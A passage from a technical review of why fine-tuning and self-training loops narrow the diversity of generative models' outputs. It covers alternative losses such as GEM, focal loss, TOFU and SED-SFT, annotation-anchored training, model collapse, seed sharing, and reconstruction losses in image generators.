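These results make it hard to blame cross-entropy itself for narrow outputs, but they come from data that captured the variety of many people. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) used the same loss on narrower data, fine-tuning a model with 2.5 billion parameters on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model's stories were more varied when the training stories were. With ordinary instruction data, diversity fell as they added training examples, and models that fitted the data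 better were less diverse. More examples increased variety in the surveys because those models started out less varied than the data, whereas a pretrained model starts out more varied than instruction data.

### Neglect and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, name two causes of narrowing. The first, which they call ignorance, is that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. If most training stories begin with a young girl and a few with a lighthouse, the model may learn only the more common opening. The second is forgetting. The base model may be able to produce a hundred other openings that aren't in the fine-tuning data, and training lowers their probability.

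Only forgetting follows from the loss, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the data, which requires losing the openings that the data lacks. A model that neglects the lighthouse hasn't trained enough or has shared its weights badly between contexts. More training should therefore reduce neglect but increase forgetting.

Klypa and Cherednichenko infer the two causes from the fact that a loss designed to counter each one raises diversity. This is weak evidence because both losses also make the model less confident in general, which could raise diversity on its own.

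### GEM and the temperature in the loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), the loss designed to reduce forgetting, in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They criticize cross-entropy for taking probability from every token except the recorded one, without limit. If the training text is "I like coffee", "tea" loses probability along with nonsense words.

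Let z be the scores, p = softmax(z) the model's probabilities, and y the recorded answer as a one-hot target. GEM also uses a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, s = softmax(z/β), with β between 0 and 1. The loss for one token is

−log p(recorded token) + Σ sᵢ log pᵢ

where training treats s as a constant when it computes the slope. Li and colleagues describe this as a game in which s controls which tokens lose probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko found a simpler description. The slope of the first term with respect to score j is pⱼ − yⱼ, as for ordinary cross-entropy. The slope of log pᵢ is 1 − pⱼ if i = j and −pⱼ otherwise, so the second term contributes sⱼ − pⱼ. The sum is

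(pⱼ − yⱼ) + (sⱼ − pⱼ) = sⱼ − yⱼ

Now take cross-entropy on the sharpened distribution and multiply it by β, which gives −β log s(recorded token). Dividing the scores by β multiplies the slope by 1/β, and the factor β in front cancels this, so the slope is again sⱼ − yⱼ. GEM therefore trains exactly like cross-entropy at temperature β. (The experiments of Li and colleagues used a slightly different, nearly linear version, for which this is a close approximation.)

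The variety comes from training at one temperature and sampling at another. Suppose there are only two tokens, β is 0.7, and training has brought the sharpened probability of the recorded token to 0.99. The sharpened scores differ by ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60. The model's own scores differ by 0.7 × 4.60 = 3.22, which gives the recorded token a probability of 0.96 and the other token 0.04 instead of 0.01.

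If every context had plenty of data, GEM would make the model more varied than the data. Li and colleagues prove that the optimum is the data distribution raised to the power β and rescaled to sum to 1. If the data are split 60/30/10 and β = 0.7, the optimum is roughly 53/32/15, with an entropy of 0.99 nats instead of 0.90. Training with cross-entropy and sampling at temperature 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 gives the same distribution.

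Li and colleagues argue that GEM is better than raising the temperature, because a higher temperature makes nonsensical tokens more likely. At the optimum, GEM has no such advantage. In practice, though, fine-tuning ends long before the optimum, and Klypa and Cherednichenko say that GEM can then produce a different model from cross-entropy with a higher temperature.

With one recorded answer, GEM has the same one-hot optimum as cross-entropy, so the 4% in the example would keep shrinking with further training, only more slowly.

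### Why not add entropy to the loss?

A more obvious way to keep variety is to subtract a multiple of the model's entropy from the cross-entropy loss. When Li and colleagues tried this with a weight of 0.1, the model's text contained fragments of other languages and stray pieces of code. They blame the slope of the entropy with respect to a token's probability, which grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko object that training works through scores and log-probabilities, and that the entropy's slope with respect to these goes to zero as the probability does.

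The objection is right, but the location of the combined loss's minimum is enough to explain the nonsense. Suppose one token is recorded, and the model spreads a total probability m evenly over the rest of a vocabulary of 128,000. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the loss is lowest at m ≈ 0.23, so nearly a quarter of the samples would be arbitrary tokens. With a weight of 0.01, m is practically zero at the minimum, so the entropy term adds no variety. Neither the recorded answer nor the entropy term shows which alternatives make sense. That information is in the pretrained model, and fine-tuning can preserve it only by keeping part of the model's original distribution.

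Even those preferences are unreliable. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 language models and found that valid tokens don't reliably rank above invalid ones. The models put too much probability on a few valid tokens, and the long tail mixes valid and invalid ones, so raising the probability of the whole tail makes both more likely.

### Focal loss, TOFU and SED-SFT

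Focal loss comes from computer vision, where it helps with rare classes. It multiplies the cross-entropy for each token by a factor that shrinks as the model gets more confident:

−(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the recorded token. Klypa and Cherednichenko use γ = 3. If only one answer is recorded, the slope is that of cross-entropy times

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

This factor is 1.29 at p = 0.1 but only 0.004 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens the model predicts badly. When a context has several recorded answers, the probabilities that minimize the loss no longer match the answers' frequencies in the data. If two answers occur 75% and 25% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of about 58% and 42%.

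Tempered focal loss, or TOFU, is Klypa and Cherednichenko's combination of the two ideas. It multiplies the GEM form of the loss by the focal factor:

−g(p) · β · log s(recorded token)

Training treats g(p) as a constant, so the slope is g(p)(sⱼ − yⱼ). They compute g from p rather than from the sharpened probabilities, which would exaggerate the weight of very unlikely tokens. They chose γ = 3 and β = 0.8.

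Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, start from the observation that many tokens in a mathematical solution have no sensible alternative. Their loss is

−log p + M · (p − ½)²

M is 1 where the model is unsure, meaning that the probabilities of its two most likely tokens add up to less than a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. In the best setting, about 70% of positions are above the threshold and receive plain cross-entropy. The squared term is smallest at p = ½ and is meant to leave some probability for other tokens. But when p is below ½, it pushes p upwards, as cross-entropy does.

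The table compares how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the recorded token in the two-token case. The SED-SFT row assumes M is 1.

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| GEM, β = 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 1.16 | 0.19 | 0.0004 |
| TOFU, γ = 3, β = 0.8 | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.0002 |
| SED-SFT | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In every row, the push is positive until p reaches 1, so for a single recorded answer, all five losses have the same one-hot minimum. This includes SED-SFT, whose squared term is never strong enough to stop cross-entropy from pushing p to 1. The changed losses slow training once the model is fairly confident. They preserve only the variety that training hasn't yet removed, so their advantage would probably shrink if training went on long enough.

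### Diversity and quality with the changed losses

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for one pass over Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instruction-response pairs. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1. The table gives averages over the six models for story endings and short prompts. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the answers to a prompt share, so a lower score means more diverse answers. Quality is a judge model's score from 0 to 5.

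| | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Prompts: Self-BLEU | Prompts: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

TOFU more than halved the wording shared between answers to short prompts, with a small loss in quality. Self-BLEU measures only wording, but TOFU also had the most meaningfully different answers on NoveltyBench for every model. λ-PR (last row), an earlier loss that ignores tokens once the model predicts them well enough, produced by far the most diverse answers, but they were also the lowest in quality.

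The models trained with the different losses in this table were all sampled at the same temperature. Since GEM is cross-entropy at another temperature, it would be more informative to compare it with a cross-entropy model sampled at a higher temperature and matched to GEM in quality.

The gains in mathematics are even harder to attribute to the loss, because the sampling temperature also differed. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled 16 solutions per problem and measured the share of problems with at least one correct solution. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this share rose with TOFU from 30.9% to 38.6% on MinervaMath and from 84.8% to 86.0% on MATH500. But the cross-entropy models ran at temperature 1, while the GEM and TOFU models ran at 0.3 because their results were unstable at 1.

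GEM increased diversity slightly in its original experiments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from several models. Semantic diversity, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 14.2 for the pretrained model, 13.9 after cross-entropy and 15.4 after GEM. Cross-entropy reduced it by only about 2%, compared with the 62% drop in Olmo 3. Entropy per token differed more between the two losses, at 0.42 for cross-entropy and 0.76 for GEM.

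The benefit was clearer when Li and colleagues drew many samples. They generated 200 attempts per programming problem to estimate the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would be correct. GEM raised this chance from 75.5% to 82.5%. With a single attempt, the chance was nearly the same for both losses, at 32.7% and 32.6%. In chat, when a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, that answer beat GPT-4's 50.4% of the time, up from 47.3%. Average performance on six general benchmarks dropped by 0.3 points after GEM and by 1.5 points after cross-entropy, as one would expect if GEM reduces forgetting.

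Chen and colleagues tested whether more variety helps later reinforcement learning, which depends on good answers appearing among the model's own samples. They fine-tuned two models on 20,000 mathematical examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | then reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | then reinforcement learning |
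| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 22.25 | 35.65 | 43.33 | 56.00 |
| GEM | 20.58 | 32.66 | 40.89 | 55.46 |
| SED-SFT | 22.04 | 37.71 | 42.29 | 57.20 |

SED-SFT was slightly worse than cross-entropy before reinforcement learning, but 2.06 and 1.20 points better afterwards. Its outputs were also more diverse, with a Self-BLEU of 35.6 for the Llama model, compared with 43.1 for cross-entropy and 38.5 for GEM. But the gain depends on how many positions the mask excludes. When it excluded 50% or 80% instead of 70%, the Llama result was 35.73 or 35.68, no better than cross-entropy, and at 20% it was 34.18. Chen and colleagues' main result uses only the setting that did best on these benchmarks, so some of the 2.06 points may be luck.

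GEM again produced more diverse outputs than cross-entropy, but it did worse both before and after reinforcement learning. Variety helps reinforcement learning only if some of the additional answers are good.

### Annotations that carry the variety

Springer and colleagues keep cross-entropy and change the data. They see an answer as the result of choosing what to write about and how to write it. Fine-tuning should change how the model writes but not narrow what it writes about. Their method, annotation-anchored training, therefore separates these choices in the text.

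During pretraining, each chunk of a document follows a short list of tags written by another language model, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During fine-tuning, tags also precede each answer, but the loss covers only the answer. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model almost nothing directly about which tags to choose, though its choices could still drift because tags and answers share the same weights. Given a prompt, the finished model writes tags, which act much like a latent code in words, and then writes an answer to fit them. The user sees only the answer.

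Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and prompted them to write stories. A judge model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and the table shows the average entropy of these labels.

| | 0.6B parameters | 1B | 2.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
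| Annotation-anchored, no tags when sampling | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The largest model closed about 85% of the gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model. The smaller ones closed 73% and 56%, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily with size. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was nearly the same as with standard fine-tuning (62.3% and 62.4% for the largest models).

The variety comes from the tags, as the last row shows. When the model skipped them and answered directly, its answers varied about as little as after standard fine-tuning. Pretraining with tags also mattered. A 1B model that saw tags only during fine-tuning scored 7.06, much closer to standard fine-tuning than to the full method.

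The measure is probably somewhat biased toward the method, because the same Qwen model wrote the training tags and labelled the stories, and the two sets of attributes overlap. On three sets of chat prompts, Springer and colleagues measured diversity by embedding distances instead, and annotation-anchored models again produced more diverse outputs than standard ones at every size.

The method's main drawback is that it can't repair an existing model, because it requires annotating the pretraining data and training again from the beginning. But the variety of the fine-tuning data matters much less. In the experiment with 5, 14 or 48 story topics, the output of annotation-anchored models narrowed far less than that of standard models. When Springer and colleagues instead varied the number of personas in the stories from 8 to 23, the variety of personas in the output barely changed.

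## Generators trained on their own outputs

A self-training loop, in which each model learns from the previous model's outputs, can lose variety even if every round minimizes cross-entropy exactly. Random drift, sharpening and selection can each cause this loss, and they differ in how quickly they reduce variety and which outputs remain.

### Random drift

Suppose a model produces N samples, and the next model fits them perfectly, so its probabilities equal their frequencies. Now draw two outputs from the new model. With probability 1/N, both copy the same sample and are identical. Otherwise they copy two different samples, which were independent draws from the old model. If D is the chance that two outputs of the old model differ, the expected chance for the new model is

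(1 − 1/N) · D

After t rounds, the remaining variety is (1 − 1/N)ᵗ · D, where D is the starting variety. It halves in about 69 rounds when N = 100, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5, and in about 6,900 rounds when N = 10,000.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a model that fits the next token separately for each context. The expected probability of each answer never changes, so the average over many loops stays at 60/30/10 while each loop moves towards giving only one answer. A loop ends with only A 60% of the time, only B 30% and only C 10%. With N = 1, the loop reaches that point in one round, which is the case of the single memorised answer.

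When a generator is trained only on its predecessor's outputs, any answer missing from those outputs is lost permanently. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. Gilestro (2026) points out in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which rare variants die out by chance and not because they are worse.

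N is the number of samples per context, so outputs for a particular prompt can drift quickly even in a loop with millions of texts. Total collapse can still be very slow. For word frequencies in the WikiText-2 corpus, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) guarantees total collapse only after around a million rounds, so it instead derives bounds on how many distinct words remain before then.

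Drift also slows if the number of samples grows from round to round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the loop as a random walk whose step size depends on the number of samples in each round. If a loop starts with 100 samples and doubles the number every round, the formula above gives a total expected loss of about 2%, however long the loop runs.

### Sharpening and selection

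Sampling at a temperature below 1 systematically narrows the output. Temperature T divides the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities (the log ratio) by T. For a 60/40 split, the log ratio is ln 1.5 = 0.405. At temperature 0.9, the samples are slightly more lopsided than the model's distribution, the next model learns those frequencies, and the sampler sharpens them again. After 10 rounds, the log ratio is 0.405/0.9¹⁰ = 1.16, a split of about 76/24. After 20 rounds, the split is 97/3.

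More samples don't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The answer that starts out more common always wins, whereas under drift an answer that starts at 40% wins 40% of the time.

Selection means that someone chooses which outputs enter the next training set. Suppose reviewers keep every B but only 90% of the A's. The ratio of A to B is multiplied by 0.9 each round, so a 60/40 split becomes 34/66 after 10 rounds and 15/85 after 20. The table gives the chance that two outputs differ in each case.

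| | Start | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift with N = 100 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Sharpening at temperature 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Selection in favour of B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Selection increases variety until the split reaches 50/50, then reduces it. The reviewers may want this narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that retraining on curated outputs optimises human preferences.

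### Real data and accumulated data

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and described how rare outputs disappear first. In the same year, Alemohammad and colleagues proved that variance shrinks to zero when each model trains only on outputs from earlier models. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on its own outputs for six rounds, using news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Diversity fell over successive rounds, and it fell most in the more creative tasks.

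These loops replaced the data every round. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that adding each round's outputs to all the earlier data, including the real data, keeps the error bounded.

The drift calculation shows why accumulating data preserves variety. By round k, the new samples are only 1/k of the pool, so their random errors shift its frequencies only 1/k as much as if they had replaced it. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/(Nk²) instead of 1 − 1/N. Since the series 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … sums to about 0.645, a loop that starts with 100 real examples and adds 100 samples per round loses only about 0.6% of its expected variety, even if it runs forever.

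Accumulation slows sharpening but doesn't stop it. At temperature 0.9, a thousand rounds of accumulation sharpen the 60/40 split about as much as seven rounds of replacement.

Training on a growing pool also takes more compute, so one may train on a fixed-size sample of it. Seddik and colleagues simulated 100 such loops with only ten samples per round, drawn evenly from the real data and all earlier models. After 500 rounds, only one loop had collapsed to a single answer. When they drew only from the most recent few models, the loops still collapsed, but later than with full replacement.

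Adding fresh real data each round also works. Suppose each round uses n samples from the model and m real ones, with m much smaller than n. Drift removes a fraction 1/n of the variety, while the real samples close about 2m/n of the gap to the real distribution. The two balance when the loop has

2m / (2m + 1)

of the real variety. The number of model samples, n, has cancelled out. As Gilestro emphasises, what matters is the number of real samples and not their share. One per round preserves two thirds of the variety, and ten preserve 95%.

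Preserving rare outputs takes far more real data than preserving common ones. An output that occurs on average once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000. The real data must also be about the right topic. In a simulation with ten topics, Gilestro found that real data about one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, but the same amount spread over all ten preserved only 7%.

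The share of real data does matter if the loop also sharpens the distribution. With a true split of 60/40 between two outputs and a temperature of 0.9, a loop with 10% real data settles at about 81/19. With 1% real data, it settles at 99/1, even if that 1% is a million examples. Gilestro's experiment with a variational autoencoder fits this, because the network concentrated probability on common outputs. Trained only on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit to one within 15 rounds. About 10% real data preserved all thirty. In a simulation without sharpening, 5% was enough to preserve most of the variety.

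An outside check on the outputs can prevent errors from accumulating, but it doesn't protect variety by itself. Gilestro simulated 60 agents adapting over 80 generations. When their score depended only on agreement with each other, they converged on a poor solution. With an outside check but no selection for diversity, they still converged too early on a worse answer. In Joffe and Clark's loop, the program under test provides the outside check.

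### Fewer words, used more evenly

Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on its own output for nine rounds. The study varied the temperature used to generate the training text but used the same sampler to measure every model. The table compares the last model with the first. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a Jane Austen novel held out from fine-tuning.

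| Training temperature | Distinct words | Chance that two random words match | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | −95% | × 2.8 | × 11.6 |
| 0.9 | −87% | × 1.9 | × 7.8 |
| 1.0 | −43% | × 0.52 | × 3.8 |
| 1.1 | +85% | × 0.03 | × 8.1 |
| 1.25 | +172% | × 0.01 | × 45 |

At temperature 1, the model used fewer distinct words, but more evenly. "The" fell from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%. Drift alone would be expected to make word use less even, so that two words drawn at random would be more likely to match. The network may have smoothed the distribution, since Gilestro found that two small sequence generators spread probability onto items absent from their training data. Srivastava's experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

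The most common word becomes less dominant above a temperature of about 0.93, but the number of distinct words grows only above about 1.04, so between those temperatures diversity rises by one measure and falls by the other. The measured change also depends on how much text is counted. At temperature 1, the model lost 24% of its distinct words when Srivastava counted only the first 13,000 words, but in samples of up to 1,000 words it had more distinct words than at the start.

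Neither measure indicates quality. Perplexity got worse at every temperature in the table, including those where both measures improved. After fine-tuning on human text, the model also used fewer words and used them more evenly, while its perplexity improved.

In a separate experiment, Srivastava started from a model adapted to real text. With top-p sampling at 0.8, perplexity rose from 50 to 2,189. With top-p at 0.95 and 10% real text, it rose only to 82, although adding real text also increased the number of training steps.

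### Repeated random numbers

The drift calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common setting in vLLM, a program for running language models, violates this assumption. When a user sets a seed, vLLM draws a random number for every possible token and outputs the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. This gives each token the correct chance of being chosen. But if a whole batch of requests has the same seed, they get the same random numbers at each position, so the same tokens tend to be chosen in unrelated texts. Training raises the probability of those tokens, and if the next round reuses the seed, they have the highest ratio by a wider margin.

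In each round, Liu and Han had a model continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 continuations and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds, for two StableLM models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. The share started at 0.98 or higher in every loop.

| Same seed for the whole batch | Same seeds every round | 1.6B | 3B |
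| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| yes | no | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| no | yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| no | no | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed quickly only when the requests shared a seed and the loop reused it. When Liu and Han then changed the sampler to give each request its own seed, the collapsed 1.6B model recovered much of its diversity, but 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had become dominant.

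Using a new shared seed each round reduces the risk of collapse but does not eliminate it. In a simplified model of the loop, Liu and Han calculate that sharing the seed makes a rare token's frequency about a thousand times more variable than it would be with 2,100 independent samples, or about as variable as it would be with two. In two of three longer runs, a single phrase eventually spread through the texts, reaching 15% of them in one run and 30% in the other.

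With separate seeds, five of the eight models tested changed slowly over three rounds, as theory predicts. The other three became incoherent, although nearly all their four-word sequences were unique.

Most conditions had only one run, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. Still, the result casts doubt on some reports of fast collapse. Kazdan and colleagues released data from a loop with Gemma-2-27B. In one round, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each, about what one would expect from a batch of 64 requests with shared seeds. Liu and Han didn't check how many other published experiments have this problem.

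### Changing the loss or the training set

In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose truncated cross-entropy, a loss that ignores any training token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. They noticed that a fine-tuned model is more confident on its own text than on unseen text, so the loss should filter out much of the text the model wrote.

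The changed losses in the previous section keep pushing a single recorded answer towards a probability of 1, whereas truncated cross-entropy stops at about 0.9. If an answer makes up 95% of the data, the model may end up slightly more varied than the data, which counteracts sharpening. But the threshold has to be right. In a simulation with a bell curve that narrowed every round, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the collapse, but at 0.80 the spread could grow without limit.

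Shabgahi and colleagues tested the truncated loss on Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters, in six stages. At each stage after the first, they had the model rewrite the whole previous dataset, then added a new batch of human text the same size as the first. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. They then measured how often the model gave true sentences about the first batch a higher probability than false ones. For Llama on Wikipedia text, this accuracy fell from 80.3% to 64.3% with cross-entropy and from 81.5% to 68.2% with truncation. Focal loss did as well as truncation, ending at 68.1%.

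The paper defines failure as accuracy below 75%. Its abstract says truncation delays failure by a factor of 2.3, but its conclusion says 1.7. Interpolating between the stages in its tables gives 1.7 for Llama and 3.4 for Gemma on Wikipedia text. On a mixture that also included mathematics and common-sense questions, it gives 1.8 for Gemma but 0.9 for Llama, which failed slightly sooner with truncation. These accuracy tests measure remembered facts rather than variety. Truncation also slowed the drift of the generated text's token frequencies away from those of the original text, which is more relevant to diversity.

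Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, leave the loss unchanged and select a more varied training set. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on 32,768 small photographs and then on the models' own images. Early models produced new images, but later ones mostly copied their training images. The generated images had formed tight clusters, which are easier to memorise. Across rounds and dataset sizes, the training set's entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the outputs' novelty, measured by their distance from the nearest training image.

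One remedy is to choose training images that are far from one another. In one training loop with accumulated data, this reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 75.7 to 44.7 after eight rounds.

Part of this gain probably came from real images, which selection for variety tends to pick because they lie outside the clusters. For photographs of faces, 65% of the selected images in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. But selection also increased novelty when only the previous model's images were available, so it has some benefit of its own.

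### Training pipelines outside the laboratory

Developers rarely replace all their data with a model's outputs, and Seddik and colleagues call repeatedly training only on synthetic data an unlikely worst case. Shi and colleagues report that Kazdan, Schaeffer and their co-authors also object that variance disappears too slowly to be a practical concern.

The objection is convincing for total collapse through drift. Pretraining data still contains a lot of human text, and the calculations above show that adding a little real data, or keeping the old data, preserves most of the overall variety. The objection is weaker for rare outputs, which may have no real examples in a given round, and for sharpening, where most of the diversity loss it causes can occur within 20 rounds regardless of the number of samples.

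Synthetic data also makes up a much larger share of fine-tuning data than of pretraining data. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data used to train a model to follow human wishes was synthetic. A high share doesn't prove that models are being trained on their own outputs in a loop, since a developer may use a fixed teacher model only once. But one round of training on synthetic data can be enough to narrow a model's output, as it was for Olmo 3's Think model.

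Training loops may also involve several models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the examples of Orca, which learned from answers by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3, which relied heavily on text from larger models. The paper analyses networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on other models' outputs. If the weight of synthetic data is small enough, the network returns to a stable state after a small disturbance. Even then, exchanging data makes the models more alike, so a user who consults several of them gets less variety than their separate real datasets would have provided.

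## Reconstruction losses that pull outputs toward an average

The losses in the previous sections compare a model's probabilities with the data. Many image generators are also trained with an output reconstruction loss, which penalises the distance between a generated image and the one real image recorded for the same input. This loss makes training more stable, but when an input has several good outputs, it can favour their average over any one of them.

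### Squared error and absolute error

Suppose the target y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and a generator has to output a number without being given y. The table gives the expected penalty for three generators.

| | Squared error | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 2 | 1 |

The last generator is perfect, since its outputs have the same distribution as the targets. But half the time its output is off by 2, a squared error of 4, so its average squared error is 2. A generator that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of only 1, although 0 is never a correct output.

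Squared error is itself a likelihood loss. If a model describes y by a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the negative log-likelihood of y is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

With σ fixed, only the squared error depends on μ. The slope of its expected value is 2(μ − E[y]), which is zero when μ is the mean of the targets for that input. A generator trained this way outputs only the Gaussian's mean and ignores its spread. Sampling from the Gaussian wouldn't solve the problem, because the best-fitting Gaussian here has mean 0 and variance 1, so the most likely output is still 0.

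Absolute error corresponds in the same way to the Laplace distribution, whose log-likelihood falls in proportion to |y − m|. The slope of the expected error with respect to m is the probability that y is below m minus the probability that it is above, so the expected error is lowest when m is the median. In the example, every number from −1 to 1 is a median, so all three generators have the same expected error. If +1 is even slightly more common than −1, the tie breaks and always answering +1 gives the lowest expected error, as with the mismatch penalty in the 60/30/10 example.

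### Variety counted as error

Lee, Ha and Kim (2019), in *Harmonizing Maximum Likelihood with GANs for Multimodal Conditional Generation*, split the expected squared error for a given input into three parts. If ŷ is the generator's output,

E(y − ŷ)² = Var(y) + (E[ŷ] − E[y])² + Var(ŷ)

The first term is the variance of the data, which training can't change. The second is the squared bias, and the third is the variance of the generator's outputs. The terms are 1 + 0 + 1 for correct sampling, 1 + 0 + 0 for always answering 0, and 1 + 1 + 0 for always answering +1. The output variance adds to the loss however good the individual outputs are, so training pushes it towards zero.

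An adversarial loss, which comes from a discriminator, is lowest when the generator matches the real distribution, including its variance. Lee and colleagues use this to prove that if an input has more than one possible output, no generator can minimize both the adversarial loss and squared error.

The proof leaves open where a weighted sum of two such losses ends up. A small calculation gives an idea for cross-entropy. Let the generator choose between −1, 0 and +1, and let p be the total probability of −1 and +1, split evenly. Cross-entropy plus λ times the expected squared error is

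−ln(p/2) + λ(1 + p)

If λ is at most 1, this expression is lowest at p = 1, so the added term does no harm. If λ is greater than 1, the minimum is at p = 1/λ. With λ = 4, the minimum is at p = 1/4, so the generator outputs 0 three quarters of the time, even though 0 never occurs in the data.

### Street scenes from label maps

Lee and colleagues tested their argument on Pix2Pix, a network that turns a map of labelled regions (road, car, building) into a photograph of a street. They gave it a noise input, trained it with four losses and compared the results by eye. With the adversarial loss alone, training was unstable and the images were unrealistic. With absolute error alone, training was stable and the images resembled the real photographs but did not look realistic. Combining the two losses produced attractive images, but changing the noise barely changed them. Earlier researchers had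 also noticed this, and some had removed the noise input because it made no difference.

The fourth loss was their own, the moment reconstruction loss. The generator makes K images for the same input, and the loss compares the real image with the average of the K images instead of with each one. In the ±1 example, correct sampling then costs 1 + 1/K. With K = 24, that is 1.04, compared with 1 for always answering 0, so almost all of the penalty on variety is gone. A second version also uses the variance σ̃² of the K outputs, with the loss

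(y − μ̃)² / (2σ̃²) + ½ ln σ̃²

where μ̃ is their average. If μ̃ is 0, this is lowest when σ̃² is 1, the true variance. The first version merely tolerates variety, and the adversarial loss has to supply it, while the second asks for the right amount.

Both versions also have a "proxy" form. A separate network first learns to predict the mean and variance of the real images for each input, and the generator then matches these predictions. This made training more stable. For filling in missing parts of faces, Lee and colleagues found no settings that worked without the proxy.

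They generated 20 images for each of 300 inputs. Their diversity score is the average distance between images made from the same input, measured in the features of a neural network. 33 people also saw each image for half a second and judged whether it was real. The realism score is 1 if they couldn't tell and 0 if they made no mistakes.

| | Realism | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random real photographs | 1.00 | 0.559 |
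| Pix2Pix with noise, adversarial loss and absolute error | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| BicycleGAN | 0.16 | 0.191 |
| Mean matched | 0.54 | 0.299 |
| Mean and variance matched | 0.14 | 0.453 |
| Mean matched, with proxy | 0.49 | 0.519 |
| Mean and variance matched, with proxy | 0.44 | 0.388 |

These generators are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because the network and adversarial loss stayed much the same. Comparing the real image with an average instead of with each output was enough to raise diversity from almost nothing. Matching the variance as well as the mean gave no consistent benefit. BicycleGAN is an earlier model that includes a latent-recovery loss.

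The gain in realism was less reliable. Four other versions, based on the median and absolute error, scored 0.17 to 0.20 on realism, slightly below Pix2Pix, with diversity between 0.37 and 0.39. The diversity score for real photographs is measured across different streets, whereas the generated images in each comparison share one layout, so it isn't a target. A diversity score of 0.519 may include more variety than the layout allows.

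For enlarging small pictures of faces, the proxy version that used both moments increased diversity from 0.005 to 0.050, but realism fell from 0.60 to 0.52. For filling in missing parts of faces, it increased diversity from 0.004 to 0.060 and realism from 0.28 to 0.33.

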